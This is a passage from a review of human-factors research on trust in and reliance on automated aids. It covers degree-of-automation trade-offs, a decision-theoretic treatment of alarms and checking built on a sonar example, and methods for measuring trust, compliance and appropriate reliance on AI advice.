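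The meta-analysis also found a much steeper trade-off in experiments that compared automation for analysing information with automation for choosing actions. In these experiments, the correlation was +0.68 for routine performance and −0.90 for recovery. Designers have reason to take this trade-off seriously, because choosing actions keeps a person involved in what is happening. However, the −0.90 is uncertain because only two of the six experiments measured recovery.

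Later work in simulated air traffic control both supports and complicates the trade-off. Griffiths, Bowden and colleagues (2025), in *Predicting Return-to-Manual Performance in Lower- and Higher-Degree Automation*, had 204 students look for conflicts, meaning pairs of aircraft that would pass too close to each other. For half of the students, automation highlighted pairs at the same altitude on converging paths and left the student to judge whether they would conflict. For the other half, it resolved conflicts by itself. In both groups, the automation failed to deal with 6 of 30 conflicts.

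Students with the highlighting aid resolved the missed conflicts faster, as the lumberjack effect predicts. They had also judged highlighted pairs throughout, many of them harmless near-misses, so they had more practice at the part of the job they had to take over.

Bowden, Gegoff and colleagues (2025), in *The Impact of Lower Degree Automation Reliability on Higher Degree Automation Failure*, used a similar simulation with 192 participants, but the automation failed only once. Participants had a highlighting aid, a resolving aid or both. The table compares how many participants missed the failure, using the group with only the resolving aid as the baseline.

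| Aids available | What failed | Share who missed the failure |
|---|---|---|
| Resolving | Resolving | Baseline |
| Highlighting and resolving | Resolving only | 8 points lower |
| Highlighting and resolving | Both | 15 points higher |
| Highlighting | Highlighting | 42 points higher |

When only the resolving aid failed, participants who also had a working highlighting aid detected the failure 23.6 seconds sooner than those who had the resolving aid alone. But the group with the least automation did worst of all when that automation failed. Bowden and colleagues think participants relied too much on the highlighting to tell them where to look.

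This fits poorly with the simple claim that less automation makes failures easier to handle. People who had only the highlighting aid resolved every conflict by hand, so they stayed practiced at it. But they had left the search for conflicts to the aid, and they failed at that search. Which task the operator stops doing may matter more than how many tasks the automation performs.

The two experiments may have had different results partly because they had different numbers of failures. Students who had already met a few conflicts without highlighting had a reason to look for more, while Bowden's participants had no such warning before their only failure. This explanation fits the worry that the first failure is the most dangerous, but it is a guess, because neither experiment compared rare failures with frequent ones.

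### The dispute over nuclear crews

Most of the participants in the 18 experiments were students doing fairly simple tasks. Greg Jamieson and Gyrd Skraaning doubted that the results would carry over to complex work, and in *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings* (2020) they tested the lumberjack effect with licensed nuclear power plant crews in a full-scale simulator. The crews carried out realistic procedures with different degrees of automation. Their situation awareness rose with more automation, contrary to the prediction, and the expected effects on workload and handling failures did not appear.

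Wickens and colleagues replied that the experiment had tested a fault in the plant, whereas the lumberjack effect concerns what happens when the automation itself breaks down or gives wrong advice. The automation was a computerised system that helped crews work through test procedures for the plant's pressure relief system. It kept working during the "failure", which was a valve in the plant that did not close. A good aid might well help a crew deal with a broken valve.

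This objection is serious, and the other points in the reply are weaker. Wickens and colleagues noted that the situation awareness measure tested whether operators knew which readings mattered, not whether they knew the current readings. They added that each condition had only eight crews, perhaps too few to detect a difference in how crews handled failures. The experiment also did not measure routine performance, so it could test only the half of the trade-off that concerns failures. When the researchers asked operators directly about feeling out of touch with the process, their answers did follow the lumberjack prediction.

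In *The Harder They Fall?* (2020), Jamieson and Skraaning responded to each criticism and kept their sceptical conclusion. Part of the disagreement is about what laboratory evidence can show. In an earlier exchange with the researcher David Kaber, they had argued that simple and complex systems differ in kind, and that averages from simple tasks therefore cannot predict how people will perform in a power plant.

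The nuclear study gives good reason to doubt that more automation always leaves a professional crew less aware of the plant, but it provides little evidence about how the same crew would cope if its computerised procedures suddenly gave the wrong step. Wickens and colleagues accept that the effect's relevance to complex workplaces is an open question.

### Harm per failure and harm in total

A more reliable system may do less harm overall even if operators handle its rare failures badly, but it can also do more. Suppose a sonar misses 10 of every 100 mines, and an operator who distrusts it studies the raw picture and finds 6 of those 10, so that together they miss 4. If engineers improve the sonar so that it misses only 5, but the operator stops looking, all 5 go undetected and the ship is less safe than before.

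If the sonar improves further and misses only 1 mine in 100, the ship is safer than it was at the start, even though the operator never looks at the raw picture. Complacency can cancel out a modest gain in reliability, but not a large one unless the remaining failures are also much more harmful. The view that rare failures do the most harm is therefore strongest for systems whose failures can destroy a ship or an aircraft, and for operators whose checking would have made a real difference.

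To keep operators ready, Bainbridge preferred to let them control the process by hand for a short time in each shift, or to have them practise on a simulator, where instructors can stage failures that operators would take decades to meet at work. She advised against making a computer fail more often to hold their attention, because they would stop trusting it. Her advice predates the experiment by Parasuraman and colleagues, but it also applies to a designer who might be tempted by that experiment to vary a system's reliability on purpose.

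Simulators cannot reproduce faults that nobody has thought of, so Bainbridge wanted training for extreme situations to teach general strategies instead of set responses. She argued that if a failure leaves only seconds to respond, too little time for even a well-trained person, the response must be automatic. If engineers cannot make that response reliable and failure would be unacceptable, they should not build the plant. Where people do have time to act, she wanted automatic systems to fail in obvious ways. She also thought the most successful automatic systems might need the most spending on operator training.

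## The case that operators respond to what an alarm is worth

A third group of researchers holds that ignoring an alarm, or leaving a gauge unchecked, is an error only if answering or checking would have been worth the time and attention the operator could have spent on other work. By contrast, people who worry about false alarms count an ignored alarm as a loss, and people who worry about rare failures count an unchecked gauge as one.

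The argument comes from decision theory, the study of how to choose when the outcome is uncertain. Sorkin and Woods (1985), in *Systems with Human Monitors*, applied it to factories, cockpits and power plants, where an automatic monitor alerts a person who makes the final decision. In 1995, David Getty and colleagues studied how quickly people respond to a warning depending on its positive predictive value (PPV), the probability that the warning is correct. Meyer worked out in 2004 how an operator should respond to alarms and to silences. Neville Moray and Toshiyuki Inagaki had used similar reasoning in 2000 to criticise research on complacency.

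### When an alarm is worth answering

Suppose that a needless response costs C, and that ignoring a true alarm costs L more than answering it would. If p is the PPV, the average cost per alarm is

- (1 − p) × C for an operator who answers
- p × L for an operator who ignores it

Answering is cheaper when p × L is greater than (1 − p) × C, which rearranges to

p > C ÷ (C + L)

If stopping the ship for a rock is a loss of 1 unit and ignoring a mine is a loss of 50, the operator should answer any alarm with more than a 1 ÷ 51, or about 2%, chance of being true. The sonar's alarms on the open seabed are true 15% of the time, so the operator should answer them even though most are false. An operator who answered all 585 alarms would lose 495 units in needless stops, while one who ignored them all would lose 4,500. An operator who matched probabilities by answering a random 15% would lose about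 3,900. On this view, false alarms still do harm because each one causes a needless stop, but they don't justify ignoring the alarm.

Workload affects whether an alarm is worth answering because C includes whatever the operator neglects while responding. In a crowded strait, stopping for a rock might risk a collision and raise C to 10 units. The cut-off then rises to about 17%, and the same alarm is no longer worth answering. Schuler's doctoral dissertation, *Navigating Imperfect Automation* (2024), describes experiments by Manzey, Gérard and Wiczorek that fit this prediction. Participants in a simulated chemical plant ignored more alarms when the researchers increased the workload of their other task. But busy people may simply fail to get round to an alarm, so the result does not prove that anyone weighed the consequences of responding.

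The same reasoning applies when the sonar stays silent. The chance of a mine is then about one in 940, so with L at 50, trusting the silence loses about 0.05 units on average. Studying the raw picture each time is worthwhile only if the effort amounts to less than that. If the loss from hitting a mine is 5,000 units instead, the limit rises to about 5, and the operator should probably check the picture. An NPV of 99.9% is therefore not enough to decide whether to rely on a system.

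### How much checking is enough

Moray and Inagaki objected that researchers could not call operators complacent without first working out how often those operators should have checked. Aerossurance's *Complacency*, an article on safety investigations, quotes them as saying that to call behaviour complacent is "to blame the operator for failure to detect signals". An operator cannot watch several displays at once, so even one who divides attention as well as possible will notice some faults late.

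A simple model shows why. Suppose that faults start at random at a rate of f per hour, that each costs h for every hour until the operator finds it, and that a check costs k and always reveals a fault. An operator who checks every T hours finds the average fault after T ÷ 2 hours. The average cost per hour is then

k ÷ T + f × h × T ÷ 2

which is lowest when T = √(2k ÷ fh).

Suppose a sonar develops a fault once in 100 hours, and an hour with an undiscovered fault is 200 times as bad as having to make one check. The best interval between checks is then one hour. If engineers make faults 100 times rarer, the best interval becomes ten hours, and the operator finds the average fault five hours late. An investigator might call the operator complacent, even though the extra checks would be more of a burden than finding faults sooner would justify.

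*A Sampling Model to Ascertain Automation-Induced Complacency in Multi-Task Environments* sets out a standard of this kind for a simulated flight with one automated task. When its authors applied the model to data from earlier research, participants with constant, highly reliable automation monitored it less efficiently. But they became more efficient over time, which is hard to reconcile with growing complacency. In this model, the best checking strategy did not depend on how reliable the automation was. That cannot hold for every task, since in the sonar example rarer faults justify fewer checks.

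Defenders of the concept of complacency accept that it needs a standard. In a 2010 review, Parasuraman and Manzey defined complacency partly as monitoring less often than some standard or optimal rate. An experiment can supply that standard. Bahner, Hüper and Manzey (2008) gave participants an aid that diagnosed faults in a simulated plant. Verifying each diagnosis required certain readings, and the researchers counted how many of these the participants looked at.

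This is better evidence than a comparison with manual control, because people who check less when automation shares the work are not necessarily checking too little. Even full verification is the right standard only when readings are easy to check or a wrong diagnosis would do great harm. Moray and Inagaki's objection is therefore strongest for laboratory tasks in which a missed fault loses the operator a few points. When a failure could sink a ship, even a rough comparison of the effort of checking with the possible harm may show that an operator who never looked should have.

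### Always following and always ignoring

An operator can often check an alarm before acting on it. Schuler presents a rule from Jessie Yang, an engineer at the University of Michigan, for deciding when to check. If a check costs K and always shows whether the alarm is true, it is worthwhile when the PPV is between K ÷ L and 1 − K ÷ C. For a sonar operator who can check with a glance that costs 0.1 units, that range is 0.2% to 90%. The operator should ignore alarms when the PPV is below the range and stop the ship without checking when it is above.

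When checking an alarm takes a lot of time or effort, there may be no PPV that satisfies both conditions. The operator should then follow every alarm if the PPV is above C ÷ (C + L) and ignore every alarm if it is below. Mixing the two makes sense only if something changes from one alarm to the next, such as the workload or the operator's own evidence.

Schuler and Yang, in *Adapting to Imperfect Automation*, watched 41 students settle into such habits over 100 ten-second trials. The students used a joystick to keep a drifting circle on a cross-hair while an aid reported whether a set of four photos contained a threat. They could open the photos to check, but the photos replaced the tracking display. Each trial offered up to ten points for tracking and five for a correct decision about the threat. The aid was right 70% of the time when it reported a threat and 84% of the time when it did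 not. The students had to discover these rates for themselves.

| Alarms followed without checking | Trials 1–25 | Trials 26–50 | Trials 51–75 | Trials 76–100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| More than 90% | 4 students | 8 | 15 | 16 |
| 10% to 90% | 18 | 17 | 12 | 10 |
| Less than 10% | 19 | 16 | 14 | 15 |

(Schuler and Yang's text reverses the 16 and 15 in the last column.)

The number of students who accepted more than 90% of silences without checking also rose, from 8 to 20. Tracking scores improved by nearly a third, while threat detection scores hardly changed.

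The bottom row may include students who checked every alarm, because the measure counts only alarms that students followed without looking at the photos. Schuler and Yang describe everyone in that row as discarding the aid. The clear shift was towards always following the alarms. Most students ended up at one extreme or the other, but the average share of alarms followed rose from 29% to 54%, which could be mistaken for a slow approach to probability matching.

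Following every alarm was probably the right choice. It earned an average of 3.5 of the five points, so checking was better only if it reduced the tracking score by less than 1.5 points. In a later experiment with almost the same task, Schuler put that reduction at about 4 points.

That experiment had 125 students in five groups, whose alarms differed in PPV. Because students lost so much by checking an alarm, the best strategy was to ignore all alarms in the three groups with a PPV below 50% and to follow them all in the other two. The table shows what students did in the last 25 trials.

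| PPV | Best response | Followed without checking | Ignored without checking | Checked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 18% | Ignore | 6% | 36% | 59% |
| 33% | Ignore | 18% | 28% | 54% |
| 46% | Ignore | 29% | 5% | 65% |
| 57% | Follow | 53% | 7% | 40% |
| 67% | Follow | 54% | 2% | 44% |

Every group except the one at 46% had moved towards the best response since the start, but students still checked far too often by this standard. In the three groups with the highest PPVs, no student ignored more than 90% of alarms in any quarter of the experiment, while 28 of the 75 checked more than 90% in the last quarter. Many of the apparent refusers in the smaller experiment were therefore probably checking.

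The estimate that each check lowered the tracking score by 4 points may be too high. Schuler compared scores in trials with and without a check, but students checked most in the early trials, when they were still learning to track. At a PPV of 46%, checking would have been the best choice if the true loss was below about 2.3 points. At 18%, the loss would have had to be below 0.9 points, so the excess checking in that group is harder to explain this way.

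### The person and the alarm as one system

An operator who checks alarms is a second detector, so the ship's safety depends on how the operator and the machine work together. The alarm threshold that works best for the machine alone can therefore be wrong for the two combined.

The table gives the total loss per 10,000 objects on the open seabed for each of the sonar's three thresholds from earlier. In the first column of losses, the ship stops automatically at every alarm. In the other two, it stops only if the operator has checked the alarm and confirmed a mine. A needless stop adds 1 unit to the loss, failing to stop for a mine adds 50, and a check adds 0.1. Checks are assumed to be always right.

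| Alarm threshold | Machine alone | Operator who checks every alarm | Operator with time for 200 checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | about 2,750 | about 330 | about 4,670 |
| Medium | about 1,000 | about 560 | about 3,480 |
| High | about 1,450 | about 1,370 | about 1,370 |

The medium threshold is best for the machine alone. An operator with plenty of time does better at the low threshold, because they can spare the time for checks and the alarm misses few mines. A busy operator needs the high threshold, because at the low one about 2,600 alarms would go unchecked, including most of the true ones. A designer cannot choose well among the three without knowing how busy the operator will be.

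Some evidence favours low alarm thresholds even for people with other work to do. In *Dual-Task Performance Consequences*, a study of imperfect alerts, an alert set to give four false alarms for every miss improved both accuracy and performance on a second task.

The table also assumes that the operator's check is independent of the alarm. If both rely on the same sonar picture, a mine-shaped rock may cause both to make the same mistake. In *Effects of Correlation and Response Bias in Alerted Monitor Displays*, a person and an alarm monitored information that overlapped fully, partly or not at all. Their joint sensitivity fell as the overlap grew, and the alarm's benefits did not always outweigh its drawbacks.

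When two detectors make independent errors, an ideal combination of their evidence has a sensitivity of

d′ = √(d₁′² + d₂′²)

which is higher than that of either alone. People usually fall well short of this. Wiczorek and Meyer had 80 students judge whether products were faulty from the lengths of bars on a screen, first alone and then with one of two aids. Half of the students learned after each decision whether they had been right.

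| Sensitivity (d′) | Better aid | Poorer aid |
|---|---|---|
| Aid alone | 2.6 | 1.05 |
| Students alone | 1.8 | 1.8 |
| Together, without feedback | 2.0 | 1.6 |
| Together, with feedback | 2.5 | 1.6 |
| Ideal combination | 3.2 | 2.1 |

(The last row applies the formula. The real ceiling was somewhat lower because the aids showed only a red or green cue, without the strength of the evidence.)

Students with the better aid would have scored higher by copying it, and those with the poorer aid by ignoring it. Feedback brought students with the better aid close to that higher score but did not help those with the poorer one. Wiczorek and Meyer suggest that students treated the task as teamwork, so they felt they should both contribute something themselves and use some of the aid's advice.

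*Benchmarking Automation-Aided Signal Detection* reports a similar shortfall with an aid that had a d′ of 3 and showed how certain it was. People using this aid performed almost as badly as the least efficient models for combining two judgements. Pairs of people working together were much more efficient.

### The 70% crossover

An aid is usually said to need about 70% accuracy before it helps at all. This figure comes from a synthesis that Wickens and Dixon published in 2007. They took 35 results from experiments that compared people using an imperfect aid with people doing the same task unaided. Participants could see all the raw information and knew, from training or instructions, that the aid made mistakes. A regression on these results estimated that people did worse with the aid than without it when it was correct less than about 70% of the time. Reliability explained only 41% of the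 variation between results.

The crossover figure is uncertain. Rein, Masalonis and colleagues (2012) reanalysed the question for the FAA in *Separation Management*, using a more rigorous method and 12 studies. They estimated the crossover at 65%, with a 95% confidence interval of 39% to 72%. They found no reliable relationship between an aid's PPV and how much it helped, so they could not give a cut-off for PPV, the number that matters most to an operator deciding whether to answer an alarm.

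Rein and colleagues evaluated a tool that warns air traffic controllers when aircraft are likely to come too close to each other. The tool scored above the confidence interval when they credited it for a large set of cases where it correctly gave no warning, and below the interval when they left those cases out. It could therefore pass or fail depending on how many harmless pairs of aircraft an analyst chose to count.

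The break-even point also need not be the same for every task. The poorer aid in Wiczorek and Meyer's experiment was right 70% of the time, which should have been the break-even point, but students did worse with it. They were right about 81% of the time on their own. An aid with the same accuracy might have helped people who found the task harder.

Any crossover, meaning a level of reliability below which people do worse with an aid than without one, is a problem for the view that operators respond to what an alarm is worth. A person who gave a poor aid no more weight than it deserved would lose little by having it, apart from some distraction. People would do clearly worse than with no aid only if they followed bad advice or spent too much effort dealing with it.

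### Where people depart from the rule

People generally respond to predictive values. Schuler pooled results from 22 studies in which participants had other work to do. For each 10-point rise in PPV, the share of alarms they followed without checking rose by about 7 points. For each 10-point rise in NPV, the share of silences they accepted rose by about 9 points. They checked less as either value increased.

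This support is weaker than it seems. An operator who followed the cost rule would switch sharply from ignoring alarms to following them at the cut-off, but the pooled results show a gradual rise in following. Averaging across people and tasks with different cut-offs could produce that pattern, but so could probability matching. Schuler also found that people switched from mostly checking alarms to mostly following them at a PPV of about 70%, and interpreted the similarity to Wickens and Dixon's figure as a sign that people check when they should. But the right point to switch depends on the costs in each experiment, and the data on checking alarms came from only three articles.

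Meyer's analysis makes the more exact prediction that compliance should depend only on the PPV and reliance only on the NPV. Wiczorek, Meyer and Guenzler tested this in *On the Relation Between Reliance and Compliance* with 60 students, who searched blurred grids of digits for a 3. Before each image, a red or green cue indicated whether it contained one. As predicted, changing the NPV from 75% to 95% made no reliable difference to how students used the red cue. But when the green cue was right 90% of the time in both conditions, students relied on it if the red cue was right 95% of the time and gave it no measurable weight if the red cue was right 75% of the time. Students saw after every trial whether they had been right, so unnoticed errors do not explain the result. Each condition had only 15 students, however.

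A rule based on PPV alone also cannot explain why Lees and Lee's drivers complied more when they could see what had set off the unwanted alarms. The drivers may have learned to tell which alarms mattered. A fuller rule could account for this by using the chance that each alarm is true, given everything the operator can see.

The more such allowances the view needs, the harder it is to refute, because almost any behaviour is sensible under some set of stakes. A fair test would set the stakes in advance. Researchers could keep the PPV constant and vary only the consequences of a needless response or an ignored alarm. If operators responded the same way whatever the stakes, the view would not describe what they do, although the rule might still be good advice. It would also count against the view if experienced operators, with clear feedback and easy checks, kept ignoring alarms that were well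 worth answering.

Outside the laboratory, such a test would have to establish whose losses count. A watch officer who stops the ship all week for alarms that turn out to be rocks loses time and irritates the captain, while the owner and the rest of the crew would bear much of the loss if the ship hit a mine. The officer could therefore have good reason to ignore an alarm even when stopping would be better for the owner and crew.

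## How trust and reliance are measured, and whether the measures agree

An officer who ignores a sonar alarm may distrust the sonar, or may be busy, sure that the object is a rock, or reluctant to explain another needless stop to the captain. The ship's log would look the same in each case. Researchers therefore measure trust separately from behaviour, usually by asking people about it, but the answers are often a poor guide to what people do.

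### Questionnaires

In 2000, Jian, Bisantz and Drury published the most cited trust questionnaire. Of the papers that *Twenty-Four Years of Empirical Research on Trust in AI* (2023) covers, 156 (13.5%) cite it. The questionnaire has 12 statements about a system, seven expressing trust and five expressing distrust, which people rate from 1 to 7. Researchers either score trust and distrust separately or reverse the distrust answers, so that a 7 becomes a 1, and combine all 12.

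Gutzwiller and colleagues reported in 2019 that the scale may be biased towards positive answers. The uneven mix of statements could add slightly to this bias. Someone who contradicted themselves by ticking 7 for every statement would average 4.5, above the midpoint of 4. Such a bias matters most when a researcher treats the score as an absolute level, for example to conclude that a crew trusts its sonar enough, and less when the researcher only compares two crews who answered the same questions.

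Trust ratings may also reflect how much people like using a system. In *Transparent Automated Advice to Mitigate the Impact of Variation in Automation Reliability*, people worked with an automated recommender for 120 trials, then rated their trust in it and its usability. The two ratings correlated strongly.

Many experimenters ask about trust only once, at the end, so an operator who lost trust after a missed mine and then regained it could give the same final score as one whose trust never changed. Short scales make it practical to ask more often. McGrath and colleagues validated a three-item version of the Jian scale in 2025. Jeevanandam and Jain (2025), in *A Hybrid Dynamic Model for Predicting Human Cognition and Reliance during Automated Driving*, asked one question about trust each time they paused a driving simulation at an intersection. But a single answer contains more random error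 than the average of the 12 answers on the full Jian scale.

### Behaviour

Behavioural measures don't depend on what people say about themselves, but each can change for reasons unrelated to trust.

| Measure | What researchers record | What else can affect it |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement | How often the operator's decision matches the system's | The operator may have reached the same decision alone |
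| Response time | The delay between an alarm and the operator's action | Other work, or an alarm that takes long to check |
| Checking | How often the operator looks at the raw data | The effort of looking, or rules that require it |
| Switching | How often the operator changes a first judgement after seeing advice | Doubt about the first judgement |
| Delegating and overriding | How often the operator hands over a task or takes it back | Workload, or a wish to stay in practice |
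| Betting | How much the operator stakes on the system being right | Attitude to risk, or stakes too small to matter |

Bets give people a reason to be honest, but a refusal to bet is easy to misread. Suppose a researcher offers a sonar operator a bet that wins 10 points if the next alarm is true and loses 2 if it is false. Accepting makes sense only if the PPV is above 2 ÷ 12, or about 17%. On the open seabed the PPV is 15%, so an operator who understood the sonar perfectly would refuse.

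Poor equipment can also make users appear to distrust automation. In *The Application of Automation Systems for Training*, Anania, Killilea and Atkinson (2018) planned a study of a US Navy simulator in which trainees for the P-8A patrol aircraft talk with automated crew members. They proposed to count how often trainees double-checked information from the automated crew and how often instructors overrode it. But speech recognition in early prototypes was less than 90% accurate, so a trainee might stop talking to the automated crew because they were tired of repeating themselves, rather than because they distrusted it.

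### Measuring compliance and reliance

The simplest measure of compliance is the share of alarms that an operator accepts, and the simplest measure of reliance is the share of silences that the operator accepts. Both include decisions that the operator would have made without the aid. In their digit-search experiment, Wiczorek and colleagues addressed this by also testing people without cues and measuring how far the cues moved each person's threshold for reporting a target.

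The calculation uses signal detection theory, this time with the operator as the detector. The operator's threshold, written c, is

c = −½ × [z(hit rate) + z(false alarm rate)]

A c of zero means the operator doesn't favor either response. A negative value means the operator reports mines readily, and a positive value means the operator wants more evidence before reporting one.

Suppose an operator judges 200 sonar pictures without an aid and another 200 with one. Each set contains 100 mines and 100 rocks. The aid sounds for 80 of the mines and 20 of the rocks, so its PPV and NPV are both 80%.

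| | Mines reported as mines | Rocks reported as mines | Operator's threshold (c) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No aid | 70 of 100 | 30 of 100 | 0 |
| Aid sounds | 72 of 80 | 12 of 20 | −0.77 |
| Aid stays silent | 12 of 20 | 16 of 80 | +0.29 |

The operator accepted 84 of the 100 alarms and 72 of the 100 silences. These shares look high, but an operator who ignored the aid and judged as before would have agreed with about 62 of each. The threshold measures remove this overlap:

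- Compliance = c without the aid − c when it sounds = 0 − (−0.77) = 0.77
- Reliance = c when it is silent − c without the aid = 0.29 − 0 = 0.29

Zero would mean that the aid made no difference. Here the alarm influenced the operator much more than the silence did.

The same theory can be used to calculate how large the shifts should be. If both kinds of mistake are equally bad and the operator's errors are independent of the aid's, the best threshold after an alarm is ln[(1 − PPV) ÷ PPV] ÷ d′, where ln is the natural logarithm. The operator's d′ without the aid is 1.05, so the best threshold is about −1.32 after an alarm and, by symmetry, +1.32 after a silence. This operator therefore gave the aid too little weight in both cases, especially when it was silent, despite agreeing with it 78% of the time.

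The method needs a good baseline. In two of Wiczorek and colleagues' groups, sensitivity without cues rose from 0.98 in the first block of trials to 1.41 in the third, probably through practice. If the researchers had tested people without cues only at the start, they might have credited the cues with this improvement. They instead alternated blocks with and without cues, which makes that mistake less likely.

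It also needs enough misses by the aid. On the open seabed, the sonar misses about 10 mines in every 10,000 objects, so collecting 20 misses, as in the example, would take about 20,000 objects. Reliance on a dependable system is therefore hard to measure in actual use.

### Appropriate reliance on AI advice

Accepting advice is useful only when the advice is right. Researchers who study AI advice use "appropriate reliance" to mean the ability to tell good advice from bad and act accordingly. They use "reliance" to mean following any advice, including an alarm.

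Most of these experiments have three steps: people make a judgement, see the AI's advice and then make a final decision. Schemmer and colleagues proposed two measures in 2023 that use only the cases in which the first judgement and the advice disagree:

- Relative AI reliance (RAIR) is the share of wrong first judgements that people correct after right advice.
- Relative self-reliance (RSR) is the share of right first judgements that people keep despite wrong advice.

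Suppose two operators each classify 100 objects as mines or rocks, and the advice they receive is right for 80. Before seeing the advice, each operator classifies 70 objects correctly. Each operator's initial answers differ from the advice 24 times when the advice is right and 14 times when it is wrong.

| | Operator A | Operator B |
|---|---|---|
| Final decisions that agree with the advice | 82 | 82 |
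| First judgements changed | 20 | 20 |
| Wrong judgements corrected (RAIR) | 18 of 24 (75%) | 8 of 24 (33%) |
| Right judgements kept (RSR) | 12 of 14 (86%) | 2 of 14 (14%) |
| Right final decisions | 86 | 66 |

Operators A and B have identical agreement and switching rates, but operator A gained 16 right answers from the advice and operator B lost four. The agreement rate doesn't reveal operator B's over-reliance because following wrong advice raises it as much as following right advice.

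Both measures are necessary because an operator who never changed a judgement would have an RSR of 100% but a RAIR of zero. One who switched at random in 40% of disagreements would have a RAIR of 40% and an RSR of 60%. Random switching always gives a total of 100%, so a higher total suggests that the operator can tell good advice from bad.

Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Conversational versus Dashboard Explainable AI for UAV Intrusion Detection*, give an example of high agreement hiding over-reliance. They had 57 people with some experience of AI review 20 alerts from a system that detects cyberattacks on drones. The system was wrong about six of the alerts. One group saw only the system's verdicts, another also had a dashboard of explanations, and a third could question a chatbot that drew on the same evidence.

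| | Verdict only | Dashboard | Chatbot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement | 74% | 86% | 89% |
| RAIR | 35% | 50% | 48% |
| RSR | 57% | 29% | 11% |
| Right final decisions | 62% | 74% | 71% |

The chatbot scored highest on agreement, but people using it kept only 11% of their right judgements when the system was wrong. Accepting every verdict would have made them right 70% of the time, so their own judgement added almost nothing to their accuracy. RAIR and RSR add up to less than 100% in every group, which suggests that people gave up right judgements more readily than wrong ones. The figures are rough, since each person saw only six wrong verdicts. Nguyen and colleagues had also chosen some alerts on which the system was confident and wrong.

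Researchers have not settled on one set of measures. Of the 22 studies reviewed in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026), ten used RAIR and nine used RSR. Ten studies took an older approach that compares only the advice with the final decision. That approach counts a wrong decision after wrong advice as over-reliance, even if the person had already made the same mistake alone. It would count eight cases of over-reliance for Operator A, although the advice did not cause six of them.

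RAIR and RSR avoid this error but require an initial judgement, which working operators seldom record before an alarm sounds. Recording one may also change how people see the advice. Raees and Papangelis note that 20 of the 22 studies tested lay people or crowd workers, so it is unclear how well these measures would work with trained crews.

### Eye movements, skin conductance and EEG

An eye tracker can record how an operator monitors automation from moment to moment without interrupting the work. Patton's (2023) doctoral dissertation, *The Influence of Trust, Self-Confidence and Task Difficulty on Automation Use*, averaged three correlations between trust ratings and how much people looked at the automation. The average was −0.31, so people who trusted the automation more tended to look at it less. Patton suggests that monitoring may be the best behavioural measure of trust.

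A sample of 41 people is small for this conclusion. Two of the three correlations came from the same 35 participants, and the third came from only six. Patton left out a fourth experiment because opening the extra information took more effort than a glance. In that experiment, people who trusted the automation more also sought extra information more often (a correlation of +0.35).

Workload can also make eye movements a misleading measure of trust. Patton describes an experiment by Karpinsky and colleagues in which people looked less at the automated task as their workload rose, even though their trust fell. Someone who saw only the eye movements could have concluded that trust had risen.

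Skin conductance and electroencephalography (EEG) don't measure trust directly. Skin conductance rises when people sweat, including when they are alert or stressed, but takes a few seconds to respond. A sonar operator's skin conductance might rise because of the alarm's noise, doubts about the sonar or the narrow strait ahead. EEG records the brain's electrical activity through sensors on the scalp and can follow changes within a fraction of a second. *The Relationship Between Trust, Control, and Automation Reliance in High-Demand Aviation Tasks* (Ranes, Vogl and Atchley, 2025), a US Army report, left such recordings out of its analysis of trust because they reflect arousal, which is closer to stress than to trust.

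Drnec and colleagues propose using these signals to predict an operator's decision to override a system before the operator acts. Decisions have measurable effects on the brain and body, and predicting a wrong override could make it possible to prevent it, even if the signals revealed nothing about trust. They proposed this for future research and did not test it.

### Measuring trust and reliance in the field

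Researchers who study working crews can't control when dangers appear, and often can't find out whether the system missed one when it gave no alarm. They have several sources of evidence, but each is limited in what it can show about cause.

Researchers can measure compliance by matching alarm logs to operators' actions, for example by counting a ship's turn within one minute of a sonar alarm as compliance. But ships also turn for other reasons, so the researcher should check how often they turn in minutes without an alarm. Even if turns are more common after alarms, the officer may have seen the danger before the alarm sounded. Logs provide better evidence of cause if the owner changes the alarm threshold on different ships at randomly chosen dates. The researcher can then compare ships that have the new threshold with those still waiting for it.

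Weekly surveys of a crew's trust can show whether trust fell before officers began to ignore alarms, as it must have if lost trust was the cause. But even if trust fell first, something else may have changed the officers' behavior. For example, a near miss could lower trust at once and lead the captain to change the ship's orders a week later.

Interviews can uncover reasons that nobody thought to put in a questionnaire, such as the annoyance that led train crews to muffle a whistle. They are weaker evidence of how much each reason matters, because people forget, don't always know why they acted and may prefer an explanation that makes them look careful. Anania and colleagues recommend surveys and interviews when the aim is to get people to accept a system, and behavioural measures when the aim is to understand performance.

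In incident reports, investigators can reconstruct how one series of decisions led to harm, but they rarely study the voyages that ended safely. Suppose crews ignored an alarm before eight of ten groundings. If they also ignored one on 80% of safe voyages, these figures would be no evidence that ignoring alarms makes a grounding more likely.

### How well trust ratings predict behaviour

Many researchers treat trust as a cause of reliance. Lee and See argue that people tend to rely on automation they trust and reject automation they do not. *How Can I Trust You?*, a study of automated driving, describes a loop in which drivers see how the automation performs, adjust their trust and then rely on it more or less. Others doubt that trust explains much of this reliance. Drnec and colleagues argue that workload, self-confidence and perceived risk also affect whether people rely on automation,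 so researchers who want to predict behaviour should study it directly.

Patton's review provides the best evidence for doubting that measures of trust and reliance agree. It covers 25 correlations between people's trust ratings and their "dependence", meaning how often they used the automation or agreed with it. The average correlation was 0.15, so differences in trust accounted for about 2% of the variation in behaviour. Her discussion section gives the average as 0.13. The correlations ranged from −0.23 to 0.71, but the highest came from an experiment with six people.

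Her table also suggests that trust is more closely related to how people respond to silence (reliance) than to how they respond to alarms (compliance). All nine correlations with reliance are positive, from 0.11 to 0.47, while the ten with compliance range from −0.22 to 0.45. In an experiment by Wiczorek and Meyer, students' trust during training correlated at 0.31 with their later reliance but did not correlate reliably with compliance, though Patton notes that they did not report the size of the latter correlation. Two other papers in her table measured both responses, and both found slightly positive correlations for reliance (0.13 to 0.20) and slightly negative ones for compliance (−0.03 to −0.22). This may be because an alarm prompts people to examine the evidence, while silence gives them nothing in particular to examine. However, the papers that supplied only compliance figures all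 found positive correlations, up to 0.45, so the difference may depend on the task.

Trust and behaviour can also respond differently when the automation changes. Patton and Wickens (2024), in *The relationship of trust and dependence*, found that greater reliability raised trust ratings about twice as fast as it raised dependence. In contrast, *Calibrating Trust, Reliance and Dependence in Variable-Reliability Automation* reports that people followed the automation's advice more often as it got better and less often as it got worse, but their trust ratings did not change.

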